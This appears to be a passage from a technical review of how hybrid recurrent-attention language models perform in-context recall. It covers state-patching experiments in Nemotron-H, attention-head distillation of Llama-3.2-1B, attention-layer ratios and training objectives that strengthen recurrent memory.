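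In Nemotron-H, a hybrid of Mamba-2 and four attention layers, the effect on "garden" grew until just before the last attention layer, then disappeared across that layer as the finished answer took over. The attention layers accounted for 95% of the shift to the finished answer. The lookup relied mainly on the name, with some influence from position. When the researchers moved Alice to another place in the second prompt, that place ranked first among seven candidates in 86% of cases.

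The recurrent layers carried the name to the attention heads that used it. In all four hybrids tested, replacing the output of selected recurrent layers with output from a run about Bob switched part of the lookup from Alice to Bob. This part resembles the matching step of induction, except that the model must infer the name instead of finding it in the question.

Kale and colleagues then took the recurrent layers after the last attention layer and replaced their state with one that held a different fact. In four of seven hybrids, this multiplied the odds of the new fact's answer by 1.3 to 2.7, and the effect depended on the name rather than the position. Recurrent layers in a hybrid can therefore look up an association by content, contrary to the stronger claims of Michalak and Abreu and of Afendulev and colleagues.

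However, the contribution is small. It multiplies the odds by 2.7, which changes the logit by about 1. Replacing one layer's state in a small pure Mamba has a far larger effect, although the tasks differ.

### How many heads and layers does recall need?

Induction normally takes two attention layers, but a hybrid may need only one if a recurrent layer below it can add information about neighbouring tokens to each token's representation. This would resemble a one-layer transformer with smeared keys. An attention layer at the bottom of the network would probably be less useful for induction, since its inputs would lack that information.

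*Probing Hybrid Language Models for In-Context Recall* compares 340-million-parameter hybrids that differ only in where their attention layers are. This placement determined whether a hybrid could recall information from its context, but it hardly affected standard language-modelling scores. In the hybrids that could recall, the answer became readable abruptly at one layer. The study traced this abrupt change to a few attention heads, both in the small models and in OLMo-Hybrid 7B.

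Distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate an existing one, gives a more precise count of the heads. In *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) ranked the 512 attention heads of Llama-3.2-1B by how much removing each one reduced accuracy at looking up pairs. They kept the top heads, replaced the others with a form of Mamba-2, and trained the resulting hybrid to imitate the original.

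| Attention heads kept | Looking up pairs | Extracting facts from web pages | Share of the original's score on retrieval-heavy tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2% | 27.7% | 49.2% |
| 5 | 90.0% | 66.0% | 88.3% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 71.1% | 95.0% |
| 20 | 99.3% | 72.5% | 95.8% |
| 512 | 99.4% | 75.3% | 98.2% |

Keeping ten heads, 2% of the total, recovers most of the lost performance, and a Qwen model gave a similar result. The near-perfect score at looking up pairs is partly due to selection, since that task determined which heads to keep. The web-page results are more informative because they come from a different task. With the ten heads in place, the recurrent state could be one-eighth the size with limited loss of performance, which suggests that a model without attention uses much of its state to compensate for weak retrieval.

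Ten heads may occupy more than one or two layers. The best 20 heads in Llama-3.2-1B were spread over eleven. Developers who add whole attention layers to a new model don't know in advance where such heads will form, so they usually include more attention than recall needs. *When to Think Fast and Slow?* (2026) cites a finding that one full-attention layer for every three to six recurrent layers is enough for transformer-level recall.

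The type of recurrent layer matters as well. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) found that, at the best ratio, hybrids with Gated DeltaNet or HGRN-2, which control their memory token by token, scored 2 to 5 points higher on recall than a transformer. Hybrids with RetNet, whose memory decays at a fixed rate, stayed near zero even with full-attention layers added. If attention alone handled recall, the choice of recurrent layer should matter much less. But the comparison is observational, and RetNet hybrids may fail for reasons unrelated to marking.

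Adding attention generally helps recall more than other abilities. *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling* (2025) found that, at 430 million parameters, hybrids outperformed non-hybrid models by an average of 29.5% on recall and 7.3% on commonsense reasoning.

### Did the recurrent layers ever learn to recall?

A weakness of all the removal experiments is that attention was available throughout training, which left little pressure on the recurrent layers to learn recall. Michalak and Abreu suggest that only the attention layers of their models learned it. Lack of capacity can't explain why the hybrids that Afendulev and colleagues tested scored zero on very short lists with only their recurrent state, since small Mambas trained without attention can recall 32 pairs.

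In *Balancing Memory Pathways*, Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence that recurrent layers can do more than they normally do in hybrids. They divided each input into a text and a question, and controlled which kind of layer could carry information from one to the other. Qwen3.5-4B answered 30.2% of questions correctly when both kinds could, 20.2% with attention alone and 5.1% with recurrence alone. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy to 34.6% with both and 25.0% with attention alone, but left it at 5.0% with recurrence alone.

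They then added a second training objective, in which attention could not reach the text and the model had to rely on its recurrent state. With the same total computation, this improved average accuracy over ordinary fine-tuning by 3.9 points in Qwen3.5-4B and 5.2 points in a version of Nemotron-H. The models also did substantially better with recurrence alone. The recurrent layers could therefore carry more information than they had been carrying, but answering questions about a text correctly doesn't show that they had learned an induction mechanism.

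Experiments with older recurrent networks also show that attention can impair what the recurrent part of a hybrid learns, at least in small models. *Delayed Attention Training Improves Length Generalization in Transformer–RNN Hybrids* (2025) combined attention with LSTMs on tasks that required both recall and keeping track of a running calculation. The plain hybrids failed on longer inputs because attention allowed them to learn shortcuts, and delaying attention training prevented this. According to *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization* (2026), such a hybrid failed on longer inputs even when the task required only calculation, although an LSTM alone could succeed.

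This doesn't make attention unnecessary. The distilled model with no attention heads had to do all its recall with recurrence, and it scored only 13.2% on the list task. But that score reflects one training method as well as the architecture. Boesch and Wee argue that developers should first give recurrent layers a short convolution and train them on gradually increasing distances, and only then decide how much attention to add. Comparing hybrids with and without that preparation, with the same split between the two memories as in Lee and colleagues' work, would show how much of the dependence on attention comes from training.
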